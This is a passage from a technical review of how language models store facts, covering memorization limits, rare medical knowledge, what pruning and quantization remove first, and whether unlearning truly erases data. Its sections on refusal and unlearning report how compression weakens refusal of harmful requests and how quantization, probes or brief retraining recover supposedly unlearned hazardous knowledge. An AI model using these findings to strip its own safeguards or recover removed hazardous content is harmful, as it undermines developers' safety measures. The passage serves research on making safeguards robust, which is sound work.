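These assumptions make the model's task easier in one respect, because Wang and colleagues count only the memory needed for the answers, not the memory needed to recognize which questions the model has seen. With 3.32 bits per fact, it can then answer every question from training correctly. In the setting of Guo and Li and of Xu and colleagues, the model has to pick out a few true statements from a vast number of false ones, and no fixed amount of memory per fact eliminates false acceptances. The task behind the new bound is harder in another respect, because the model can't decline to answer and facts it never saw also count. The realistic case for a patient's question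 about a drug probably lies in between.

The bound also shows that minimizing average error can be a poor goal. Suppose a model has seen the answers to 5,000 questions and has 160 bits to store them. If it spreads the bits over all 5,000, it can answer up to 17 percent correctly, but none of its answers is reliable. If it stores 48 answers exactly and guesses the rest, it always gets those 48 right, though its overall score is only 11 percent.

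Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. They taught Qwen3-8B random digits for invented names, using adapters of three sizes. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank. The table shows error rates on names the model had trained on. Guessing would give an error rate of 90 percent.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
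| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Interference between facts is a likelier cause of these errors than a lack of capacity in the adapter. The rank-4 adapter has about 3 million parameters, and 8,192 digits contain only 27,000 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per parameter. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the errors either, because the model saw each fact 20 times in every case, and that was enough when there were only 512 facts. With more facts, more updates for other names come between two exposures to the same fact, and these can interfere with what the model learned.

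### What evaluations of medical knowledge find

Rayeed and colleagues examined whether larger models know more drug contraindications. They tested five versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 600 questions about approved uses and 600 about contraindications. Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 20 percent. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on approved uses rose from 32 to 50 percent. On contraindications, it stayed between 22 and 27 percent at every size.

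The difference in coverage is too small for capacity alone to explain why models learn contraindications less well than approved uses. Under the threshold rule that Gu and colleagues measured, a fact half as common needs a model only about 1.8 times as large, and the largest Qwen2.5 model is 28 times the size of the smallest. Contraindications may be much rarer in the training text than in Wikipedia and research abstracts, or something else may prevent models from learning them. Even among facts that Wikipedia names, the largest model got 84 percent of approved uses right and only 40 percent of contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses at the start and leave warnings in long lists.

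The effect of model size is clearer in the diagnosis of rare diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the clinical findings of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. They compared ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, with less rare ones. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct.

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
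|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion parameters | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with written reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Search of a disease database | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did equally well on less rare diseases, but DeepSeek, the larger model, was almost four times as accurate on ultra-rare ones. This is consistent with extra capacity going to rarer facts, but the DeepSeek models are also newer and were trained on different data. The database search shows that many of the ultra-rare cases could be solved from the same findings, although its score fell to 5.2 percent under a stricter check for overlap between the database and the patient records.

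Diseases that are rare among patients are also not always rare in text. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that were equally common in text, the gap in accuracy remained, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out exposure as the cause.

Other evaluations also show that models do badly on rare medical facts, though they provide less evidence about why. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* cites a study, MIMIC-RD, in which open models missed about 60 percent of patients' rare diseases even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt. In *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), accuracy on simple medical facts ranged from 41 percent for signs and symptoms to 93 percent for clinical drugs. The errors were concentrated on rare terms such as "swallow syncope" (fainting caused by swallowing). The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*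 cites earlier research in which medically trained models handled common drug interactions well but failed on rare ones.

Some wrong answers have little to do with missing facts. *RxSafeBench* (2025) placed 1,380 drug interactions in simulated consultations and asked models to choose among three medications. The best proprietary model, GPT-4, was right 30 percent of the time. Random guessing would score about 33 percent if one option is correct, so something in the questions probably drew the models towards wrong answers. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, three models generally did worse when a prompt listed four to six drugs than when it listed two. Longer lists contain more pairs to check, and a model may miss some even if it knows every interaction.

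None of these evaluations shows whether a model gets a fact wrong because it lacks capacity or because the fact appeared too rarely in its training data. To tell the two apart, researchers would first have to count how often each medical fact appears in that data. OLMo 2 would be a good model to start with because its training data are public.

There is also evidence that models can retain rare facts, since a small and roughly constant number of documents can have a lasting effect on models of very different sizes.

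### What repetition, lookup and abstention cost

The most direct remedy is to repeat important facts more often in training. Repeating each of PrimeKG's 30,675 contraindications a thousand times, in sentences of 20 tokens, would take about 600 million tokens, or 0.004 percent of a training text of 15 trillion. Storing the facts would take the 415,000 bits calculated above. Both amounts are small. But nobody knows whether a thousand repetitions would be enough in so large a text, because in Gu and colleagues' experiments a fact's share of the text mattered more than the number of exposures. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that placing the repetitions late in training should help. Developers can also raise a fact's share by subsampling other facts or by restating the important fact more compactly.

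The wording of each fact should vary, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models could hardly answer questions about facts they had seen in only one form. After Wang and colleagues taught a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 2,048 facts in two forms each, it got 5 percent of direct questions and 20 percent of reworded ones wrong. Guo and Li's experiments suggest that training should also include false claims marked as false, because putting more weight on true statements also makes a model more likely to accept false ones. The main limitation is that someone has to decide in advance which facts matter.

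Looking facts up avoids that choice and needs almost no capacity for the facts themselves. The model still has to store how to search and read, but the capacity this takes does not grow with the number of facts. Rayeed and colleagues found that models can use written warnings well. When three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters received a passage naming the right condition, their accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on contraindications and by 11 on approved uses.

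However, the source has to contain the answer. Replacing passages from Wikipedia and research abstracts with passages from drug labels raised accuracy on contraindications from 40 to 56 percent when the label named the condition, but lowered accuracy by 5 points when it did not. It also matters which part of the label a system searches. The label's "Contraindications" section named fewer than 3 percent of the database's contraindications, compared with 23 percent for the whole label, because most of the specific warnings appear elsewhere. A model that is confident in a wrong answer may never search, which is a reason to look up every drug safety question regardless of the model's confidence.

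The third remedy is to train a model to say that it doesn't know. A crude version is a general tendency to decline questions of a certain type. This takes few bits, but it also suppresses answers that the model has stored. On contraindication questions with an option for "not enough information", Qwen2.5-7B chose that option 51 percent of the time and Granite-3.1-8B 67 percent, far more often than on questions about approved uses.

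A model needs much more memory to decline only the questions it can't answer. If it holds the answers to a random 1 in 1,000 possible questions, a perfect record of which ones takes about 11 bits per answer. That is more than three times the 3.32 bits needed to store an answer with ten possibilities. Real knowledge is not random, and a model can often predict that it lacks an answer from general signs, such as an unfamiliar drug name. These signs help least with obscure facts about familiar drugs, such as the ciprofloxacin warning.

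Abstention also can't supply correct answers. If a model is right in a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the cases it answers is at most p ÷ c, capped at 1. Jiang and colleagues apply this limit to the small models, which were right on at most 4.6 percent of ultra-rare diseases. If such a model answers one case in ten, no method of choosing the cases can raise its accuracy on them above 46 percent.

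Withholding a prediction can also be risky. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system. The clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

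## What does shrinking a trained model remove first?

Researchers can directly test what a trained model keeps under a smaller budget by asking it the same questions before and after compression. If compression followed the knapsack theory, the model would lose the exact wording of single documents first, then rare facts, and grammar last. It is less clear where a disposition, such as refusing harmful requests, would come in that order.

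### How pruning and quantization change the weights

Most of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers that multiply a layer's inputs. Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest of a small set of values. In a simple 4-bit scheme where the largest weight in a group is 0.7, those values are 0.1 apart, so 0.23 becomes 0.2 and 0.04 becomes 0.

Pruning sets some weights to zero. Wanda, a widely used method, runs a sample of text through the model and scores each weight as

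|weight| × size of the input that it multiplies.

One pruning method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, measured on a sample of text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.9 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.09, so it goes before a weight of 0.2 on an input of size 2, which scores 0.4. The sample is usually small. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens, in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*. A fact that comes up once in a million tokens would probably not appear in that sample, so the scores would do little to protect weights that matter only for that fact.

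Training a small model from scratch can arrange all its parameters to suit its size. A compressed model inherits an arrangement that suited a larger model, in which a fact may depend on many weights and a weight may serve many facts. Wanda is also designed only to keep each layer's output on the sample nearly unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not preserve the whole model's computation. Compression can therefore destroy what a small model would have learned. It can also keep facts too rare for a small model to learn, since rounding to 8 bits halves the memory and removes almost nothing.

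### Exact wording

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They gave every head an on-off switch and trained only the switches. The training penalized heads that stayed on and any rise in perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss in nats, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

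In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, this turned off 729 of the 1,200 heads, or 61 percent. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 16 tokens, reproduced the next 16 exactly. The number of memorized passages fell from 5,590 to 315, while perplexity on held-out WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Turning off the same number of heads at random left only 140 memorized passages, but perplexity rose to 147, so the model recited less because it could barely predict text at all.

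The fall from 5,590 to 315 overstates how much information the model lost, because a single wrong token prevents an exact match. If each token had an independent 84 percent chance of staying the same, only 6 percent of the 16-token continuations would still match. The pruned model also remained unusually confident on memorized passages, where its most likely token was typically about 47 times as probable as the second most likely, compared with 6 times on other text.

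The improvement in perplexity is also narrow, since the switches were trained on text from the same benchmark. Pruning guided by a different benchmark, LAMBADA, removed 558 heads and left 1,334 memorized passages. The main results give each pruned model's score only on the benchmark that guided its pruning, so they don't show what else the model lost.

Earlier results were less favourable. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest weights from Pythia models. The largest model recited 2.2 percent of test passages before its attention layers were pruned and 0.8 percent after, but its perplexity rose from 7.4 to 10.8.

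### Directions that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI research company Goodfire looked for a general sign of memorized content. A direction in weight space is a combination of changes to many weights, and the curvature along it measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move that way. For a single memorized passage, some directions have high curvature, because a slight change to the weights along them stops the model from reciting the passage correctly.

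Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains why averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose moving the weights in one direction adds 10 to the loss on one text in 10,000, and moving them in another adds 0.1 on every text. The average loss rises by 0.001 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the direction that affects only one text looks almost flat, while the shared direction looks curved.

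To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they recorded the inputs a and the gradients g, which measure how the loss responds to each output. They then computed two averages,

A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.

Each eigenvector of G, paired with an eigenvector of A, gives one direction for the weight matrix. The curvature along it is roughly the product of the two eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues kept the directions with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in the feed-forward layers of three late blocks, with the following results:

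| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of facts. It fell by 78 percent on the heads of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. The ranking by frequency is rough because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

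This is close to the order in the knapsack theory, since removing a flat direction adds little to the average loss. Arithmetic fits less well, because a rule for addition is compact and widely useful, yet arithmetic suffered more than facts did. In one word problem, the edited model correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160 but gave the answer as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorized sums or relied on narrowly used directions for exact calculation. If so, this kind of edit removes whatever depends on such directions, whether fact or skill.

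The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. A test on an image classifier gives cleaner evidence that memorized content can be separated from general rules, because the researchers had given 10 percent of the training images random labels and so knew what the model had memorized. After the edit, the share of these images that the classifier gave their random label fell from 82 to 3.5 percent, and the share it labeled correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 percent.

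### Facts and the ability to use a prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin, Clement and colleagues measured how much pruning different abilities could withstand. Across four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, they looked for the largest share of weights they could remove without lowering average accuracy by more than 5 percent of its original value. They could remove 30 percent for trivia questions answered from memory, 50 to 60 percent when the prompt contained the answer, and 60 to 70 percent when the models had to learn a rule from examples in the prompt.

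Separately trained models showed a similar pattern. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced accuracy on questions answered from memory by more than 5 percent, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters still did nearly as well as the largest when the prompt supplied the answer. Jin and colleagues conjecture that one small mechanism may be enough to learn many kinds of rule from a prompt, which resembles Li's contrast between facts and skills. Their comparison shows that pruning and training a smaller model affect the same broad abilities first, but it doesn't show that models lose the same facts under both methods.

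Later work supports the result for pruning. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on questions that rely on stored knowledge fell sharply early in pruning, while some larger models kept their scores on reasoning tasks until 50 to 60 percent of the weights were gone. Quantization usually does less damage. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that storing weights in 4 or 8 bits modestly reduced factual recall, with larger losses in smaller models, and occasionally improved it. What quantization affects first is also less certain, since *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) found reasoning the most sensitive to numerical precision. Memorization was especially sensitive to the sample text used to guide the quantization.

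Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, provide the best evidence on which facts a model loses. In four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, they rounded the activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, to 4 bits. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23 percent. They judged how obscure a fact was by how many of the other three models could answer the question about it. Models lost facts six to eight times as often when none of the others could answer as when all three could.

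This loss can't be due to a shortage of storage, because rounding activations leaves the parameters unchanged. The parameters still held the facts, but the model could no longer retrieve them reliably. Random noise of the same size made the model fail on the same kinds of facts. This fits the superposition account, in which rare facts leave weaker signals. When rounding the weights makes a model forget an obscure fact, a trace of that fact may likewise remain in the parameters.

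Shrinking a model can leave it with partial knowledge. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), heavily quantized small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. Perplexity can miss this failure because common words dominate the average.

### Why average scores hide changed answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressing a model usually changed its accuracy by 2 percent or less, but often switched 5 percent or more of its answers between right and wrong, and in one case 13.6 percent. Accuracy changes little when the switches in each direction mostly cancel out. For example, suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and compression makes 60 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 110 answers have switched.

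*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives how often this should happen. A model chooses the option with the highest score, and compression adds an error to every score. If the errors are random, with standard deviation σ, a choice changes when they outweigh the gap between the top two scores. For small errors,

share of choices that change ≈ ρ(0) × σ ÷ √π,

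where ρ(0) measures how common near-ties are. The share grows in proportion to σ. The loss grows roughly with σ², according to an approximation that Sathyanarayanan and Xu use. An error one tenth as large therefore adds only a hundredth as much to the loss but still changes a tenth as many choices. Real compression is slightly less disruptive than this model of it. When random noise changed the models' probabilities by the same overall amount as compression, it typically changed 14 percent more choices.

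Gains and losses in correct answers come closest to balancing on multiple-choice tests, where a random change can produce the right option. Losses exceed gains when a model has to produce a name unaided. On such tasks, Sathyanarayanan and Xu's models lost three to seventeen times as many correct answers as they gained.

An unreliable grader can also inflate counts of changed answers. For some datasets in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), only 40 to 55 percent of the changes in bias that an automated grader reported were real.

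### Refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during alignment training. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) studies how compression affects this behavior, using a "refusal direction" that earlier work found in models' activations. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

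Chhabra and Khalili found such a direction in every compressed version of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B that they tested. After quantization, its cosine similarity to the original direction was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. After they pruned half the weights, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90. They conclude that pruned models are less safe than quantized ones because of this shift.

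Their results for Llama 2 don't support such a close link:

| Version of Llama 2 | Similarity to the original refusal direction | Harmful requests without a recognized refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 16% |
| Wanda, guided by refusals of harmful requests | 0.35 | 17% |
| Wanda, guided by harmless instructions | 0.54 | 17% |
| Removal of the smallest weights | 0.34 | 60% |

The direction moved about equally far in the second and fourth rows, but refusal collapsed only in the fourth. Some of the apparent movement may also come from how the researchers chose the directions. In most pruned models, they took the new direction from a different layer or token position than the original. In the one pruned model where the layer and position both stayed the same, the similarity between the new and original directions was 0.90.

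An intact direction doesn't guarantee refusal either. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantized version where Kadadekar measured it. Yet in nine of the 51 versions, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, quantized with a 4-bit method called GPTQ. Formats with about 5 bits or more per weight changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

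The small Llama model seems to have lost a disposition while keeping its fluency. It may also have lost many facts, but the quality scores would not necessarily show this because they measured coherence and similarity to reference texts, not obscure knowledge.

### Refusing, complying and producing nonsense

Chhabra and Khalili counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I cannot". By that measure, nonsense counts as compliance. Elluru and colleagues avoided this problem by having another model judge whether each response was coherent. They pruned LLaVA, a model with a 13-billion-parameter language component that answers questions about images, and tested it on harmful requests:

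| Compression | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Coherent compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% of weights pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

As pruning of LLaVA increased from 30 to 50 percent, refusals fell by almost 10 percentage points, compliance fell by 8, and incoherent output rose by 18, so most of this change is general damage. The smaller decline in refusals up to 30 percent pruning is more likely to reflect a lost disposition to refuse, because about half of the missing refusals turned into compliance. However, LLaVA complied with most harmful requests even before pruning, so it is a weak example of a model with safety training.

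Elluru and colleagues also pruned only the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal. The refusal rate was 32.5 percent, almost the same as when they pruned random components. Refusal in this model does not seem to depend on a separate set of components that compression could remove on its own.

### Stereotypes and guessing

Rath and Maliakkal asked pruned models 12,148 questions about people whose descriptions did not contain the answer. The correct choice was always "unknown", and one of the other two options matched a stereotype. The table shows how often models chose the stereotype after pruning with Wanda.

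| Model | Original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | Rise in perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% |

Random guessing would pick the stereotyped answer 33 percent of the time, so the results at 70 percent pruning look mostly like guessing. Rath and Maliakkal stress that, of the questions on which a model had never chosen the stereotype in five runs before pruning, 48 to 59 percent drew that answer at least once afterward. But that range falls between the 33 percent expected if a model repeated one random guess in all five runs and the 87 percent expected if it guessed afresh in each.

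At 50 percent pruning, Mistral chose the stereotype more often than chance in all five categories of question, although its perplexity had hardly changed. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps weights that are active in ordinary text and removes others that help a model withhold judgment. This could explain Mistral's result, but the other two models showed no such effect at the same level of pruning, even though their perplexity rose much more.

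### Do values go before facts?

These results do not support a fixed order. Llama 2 refused plain harmful requests about as often after losing half its weights as before, at least when they were pruned with Wanda, but Jin and colleagues found that other models lose facts well before that point. The small quantized Llama 3.2 refused far less often but stayed fluent. A proper comparison would track obscure facts, refusals and coherence together in the same model as compression increased, and none of these studies did so.

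What is removed first also depends on the text used to decide which weights to keep. When Wanda used refusals, requests with adversarial suffixes (strings of text meant to defeat safety training) succeeded 13 percent of the time against Llama 2, compared with 24 percent when it used harmless instructions. The version pruned using refusals scored 4.5 points lower on a set of science questions but 4 points higher on a test of inference. Both versions had the same number of weights left, so the difference came from which weights were kept.

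A disposition that no longer shows in a model's behaviour may still be partly present. Chhabra and Khalili modified one layer of each pruned model to amplify its remaining output along the original refusal direction. This reduced successful harmful requests by up to 41 percent with little effect on general ability, though the worst-affected Llama 2 still failed to refuse about 48 percent of plain requests. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that pruned models often reached the correct answer but then repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Adding a direction associated with stopping improved accuracy without retraining, which suggests that the apparent loss of reasoning ability was partly a failure to stop.

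## Does unlearning erase information or hide it?

Compression can make a model stop showing a behaviour while traces of it stay in the parameters. The same may happen when developers deliberately try to remove knowledge, such as someone's private data, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Retraining the model on filtered data would remove this knowledge, but it costs about as much as the original training. Unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead.

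### A model that never saw the data

In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word for its original meaning. Let F be the part of the training data that the model should forget. Training involves chance, so retraining without F could produce many different models, some more probable than others. Unlearning is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would. It is approximate if the two distributions are close:

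distance(unlearned models, models retrained without F) ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The distance can compare the models' parameters or their behaviour.

Yoon, Jun and No argue that most unlearning methods for language models, though they can be useful, don't aim to match a model retrained without the data. Some lower the probability of certain answers, while others scramble the model's activations, replace one fact with another or teach the model to decline. For example, suppose a developer trained a model on someone's worked mathematical solutions without permission. If the model can no longer solve those problems but keeps the skill it gained from them, it has not unlearned the data unless retraining without the solutions would have given it the same skill.

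Common benchmarks often miss this difference. TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, includes a comparison with a retrained model, but several later papers use only the questions. WMDP measures only whether a model gets worse at answering questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A lower score isn't always better, since a retrained model might answer some questions using what it learned elsewhere.

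Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure in terms of information. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer and θ′ stands for the weights after unlearning, the method has erased the answer only if

I(θ′; Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. The definition applies only to facts that a model can't guess from others.

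### What the training objective leaves alone

Most unlearning methods minimize a sum of two terms,

forgetting loss + α × loss on data to retain,

where α sets how strongly training protects the model's other abilities. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, test three versions of the first term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes the correct answer less probable. A preference method treats the correct answer as an example of bad output. Refusal training makes "I don't know" more probable.

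Neither term in the sum measures how many bits about the fact remain in the weights. A model that knows nothing about the World Health Organization would give 1948 and 1949 equal probability. If gradient ascent pushes the probability of 1948 down to 1 percent, anyone who sees the two probabilities can work out the right answer, so the weights still contain the bit even though the model answers wrongly. Refusal training can also succeed without changing the stored facts, by adding a rule about when to decline. Larger changes to the weights risk raising the second term, which favors a small change that blocks the answer.

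Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model can retain an answer with no trace of it in the output. The last layer turns the model's final representation of its input, a vector R, into a score for every token, V = WR + b. If moving R in some direction v raises all the scores by the same amount, the output probabilities don't change, because they depend only on differences between scores. The model can therefore store the answer along v without affecting what it writes.

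More generally, suppose that one step along v changes all the scores by a common amount, give or take ε. Under the theorem's assumptions, the output then carries at most

ε² × Var(μ)

of information about the answer, where μ is the average position along v for each possible answer. The theorem also gives a minimum for the information in R, and that minimum doesn't depend on ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the output reveals nothing while R keeps the answer. This shows that suppression and erasure can come apart. Whether they do in practice is a matter for experiment.

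### How much comes back

A recovery test measures how much supposedly unlearned knowledge returns after a small further change to the model. Deeb and Roger designed theirs so that the change could not simply teach the facts again. They applied unlearning to a whole set of independent facts, trained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so correct answers about the untrained facts must come from guessing or from information still in the weights. They report

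recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model,

with both models measured after the same further training.

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The facts, which the model had learned in pretraining, included the years of twentieth-century events, answers to exam questions and answers to questions about hazardous subjects. When unlearning lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent, every recovery rate was above 88 percent.

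This ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70 percent on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25 percent by guessing and have a recovery rate of 36 percent. After subtracting guesses, a recovery rate of 88 percent in this example still means that about four fifths of the knowledge came back.

The result was different for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery rates were below 35 percent for two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31 percent accuracy after the same further training, so there was little sign of remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look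 more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

Protecting other abilities doesn't seem to be what preserves the facts. Recovery often remained high when Deeb and Roger left out the term of the objective that protects those abilities. With one method, recovery stayed high even after unlearning had reduced accuracy on other questions to 25 percent.

To check that their test can detect hidden knowledge, they also built a model they knew was hiding some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent, and the recovery test brought it back to 83 percent. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a model might hide each fact in a different way.

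### Why rounding can bring a text back

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that rounding a model's weights can recover unlearned knowledge without further training. The paper tested models that had learned the Harry Potter novels or recent news articles and then undergone unlearning. Before rounding, models unlearned with methods that protect other abilities kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they should have forgotten. After rounding to 4 bits, they kept 83 percent.

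The table shows how closely models continued passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Protected" means the objective also kept the model's predictions on other text close to the original.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, protected | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
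| Preference method, protected | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the two protected models look like the retrained one, but rounding their weights brings back text they were meant to unlearn. This kind of rounding uses only the weights, so the text must have been in them already. Gradient ascent alone passes this test, but it also reduced to zero the model's score on material it should have kept.

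The explanation lies in how little the weights move. At N bits, the rounded weights are all multiples of

Δ = largest weight ÷ 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 200, rounded values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8. Rounding to 8 bits keeps the change, giving 3.1 and 7.8, but rounding to 4 bits turns both values into 0. Zhang and colleagues note that unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of about 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for training Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Such low rates tend to change weights only slightly, so after coarse rounding most weights of the unlearned model can end up at the same values as those of the original.

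If small updates cause the recovery, larger ones should prevent it, and they did. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the novels. The protected gradient-ascent model then scored 16.6 before rounding to 4 bits and 16.4 after. But it also scored lower on related material that it should have kept, with 36 after rounding compared with 51 under the ordinary method.

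### What hidden states still contain

Larger updates did not prevent other kinds of recovery. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the same remedy on news articles, where it lowered the score for reciting the articles from 56 to 0. After brief further training on a small part of the forgotten material, the score rose to 40. This test is less strict than Deeb and Roger's, since training on one passage can help a model recall others from the same article.

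In their main experiments, they examined hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. For each layer, they trained a new output layer, or probe, on 80 percent of the questions about the forgotten material and tested it on the rest. One question was in what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a party. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes a few layers before the output gave the correct year, 2005. Probes also recovered forgotten material from models that had unlearned invented authors or hazardous biology.

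These probes have to write the answer, so they test more than whether a model can pick the right option. They may also learn clues from their training questions, especially for the invented authors, where 400 questions concern just 20 people. Running the same probe on a retrained model would show how much of the apparent leakage comes from such clues.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found strong correlations between leftover knowledge in a model's representations and the success of attempts to extract it, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten content tends to return when a model is trained further, even on harmless data that doesn't include that content. Ideally, the same training would recover nothing from a model retrained without the forgotten content.

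Reisizadeh and colleagues propose training a model against the probes, so that the answer is hard to read from several layers at once. On the news articles, the recitation score after further training was 27 with this approach, about a third lower than the 41 for a method designed to resist recovery. (Their text gives a reduction of 61 percent, which doesn't match their scores.) But this is only a partial remedy, because when they sampled 64 answers to each question about the invented authors, the leakage score was still 74, compared with 84 before unlearning.

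Training directly on a measure of leftover knowledge is also risky. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which covers eight unlearning methods and 398 public models, found that suppressing one such measure made models seem to retain less knowledge but increased later recovery. Reisizadeh and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they kept retraining their probes as the model changed.

### Frequent facts are harder to unlearn

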